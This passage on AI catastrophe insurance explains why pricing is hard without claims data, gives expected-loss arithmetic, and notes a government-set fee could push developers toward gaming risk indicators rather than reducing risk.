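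Pricing is the harder problem because insurers have no claims record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A fair annual charge for a $100 billion loss would be $1 billion if the chance were 1 in 100 a year, but $10 million if it were 1 in 10,000. A government could set a fee anyway because it does not need to make a profit, and even a rough fee would give developers a reason to reduce their risk, provided the fee fell as they became safer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that reliable signs of such risks may be hard to find, and if the government chose the wrong ones, developers would spend money on improving their scores without making a catastrophe less likely.
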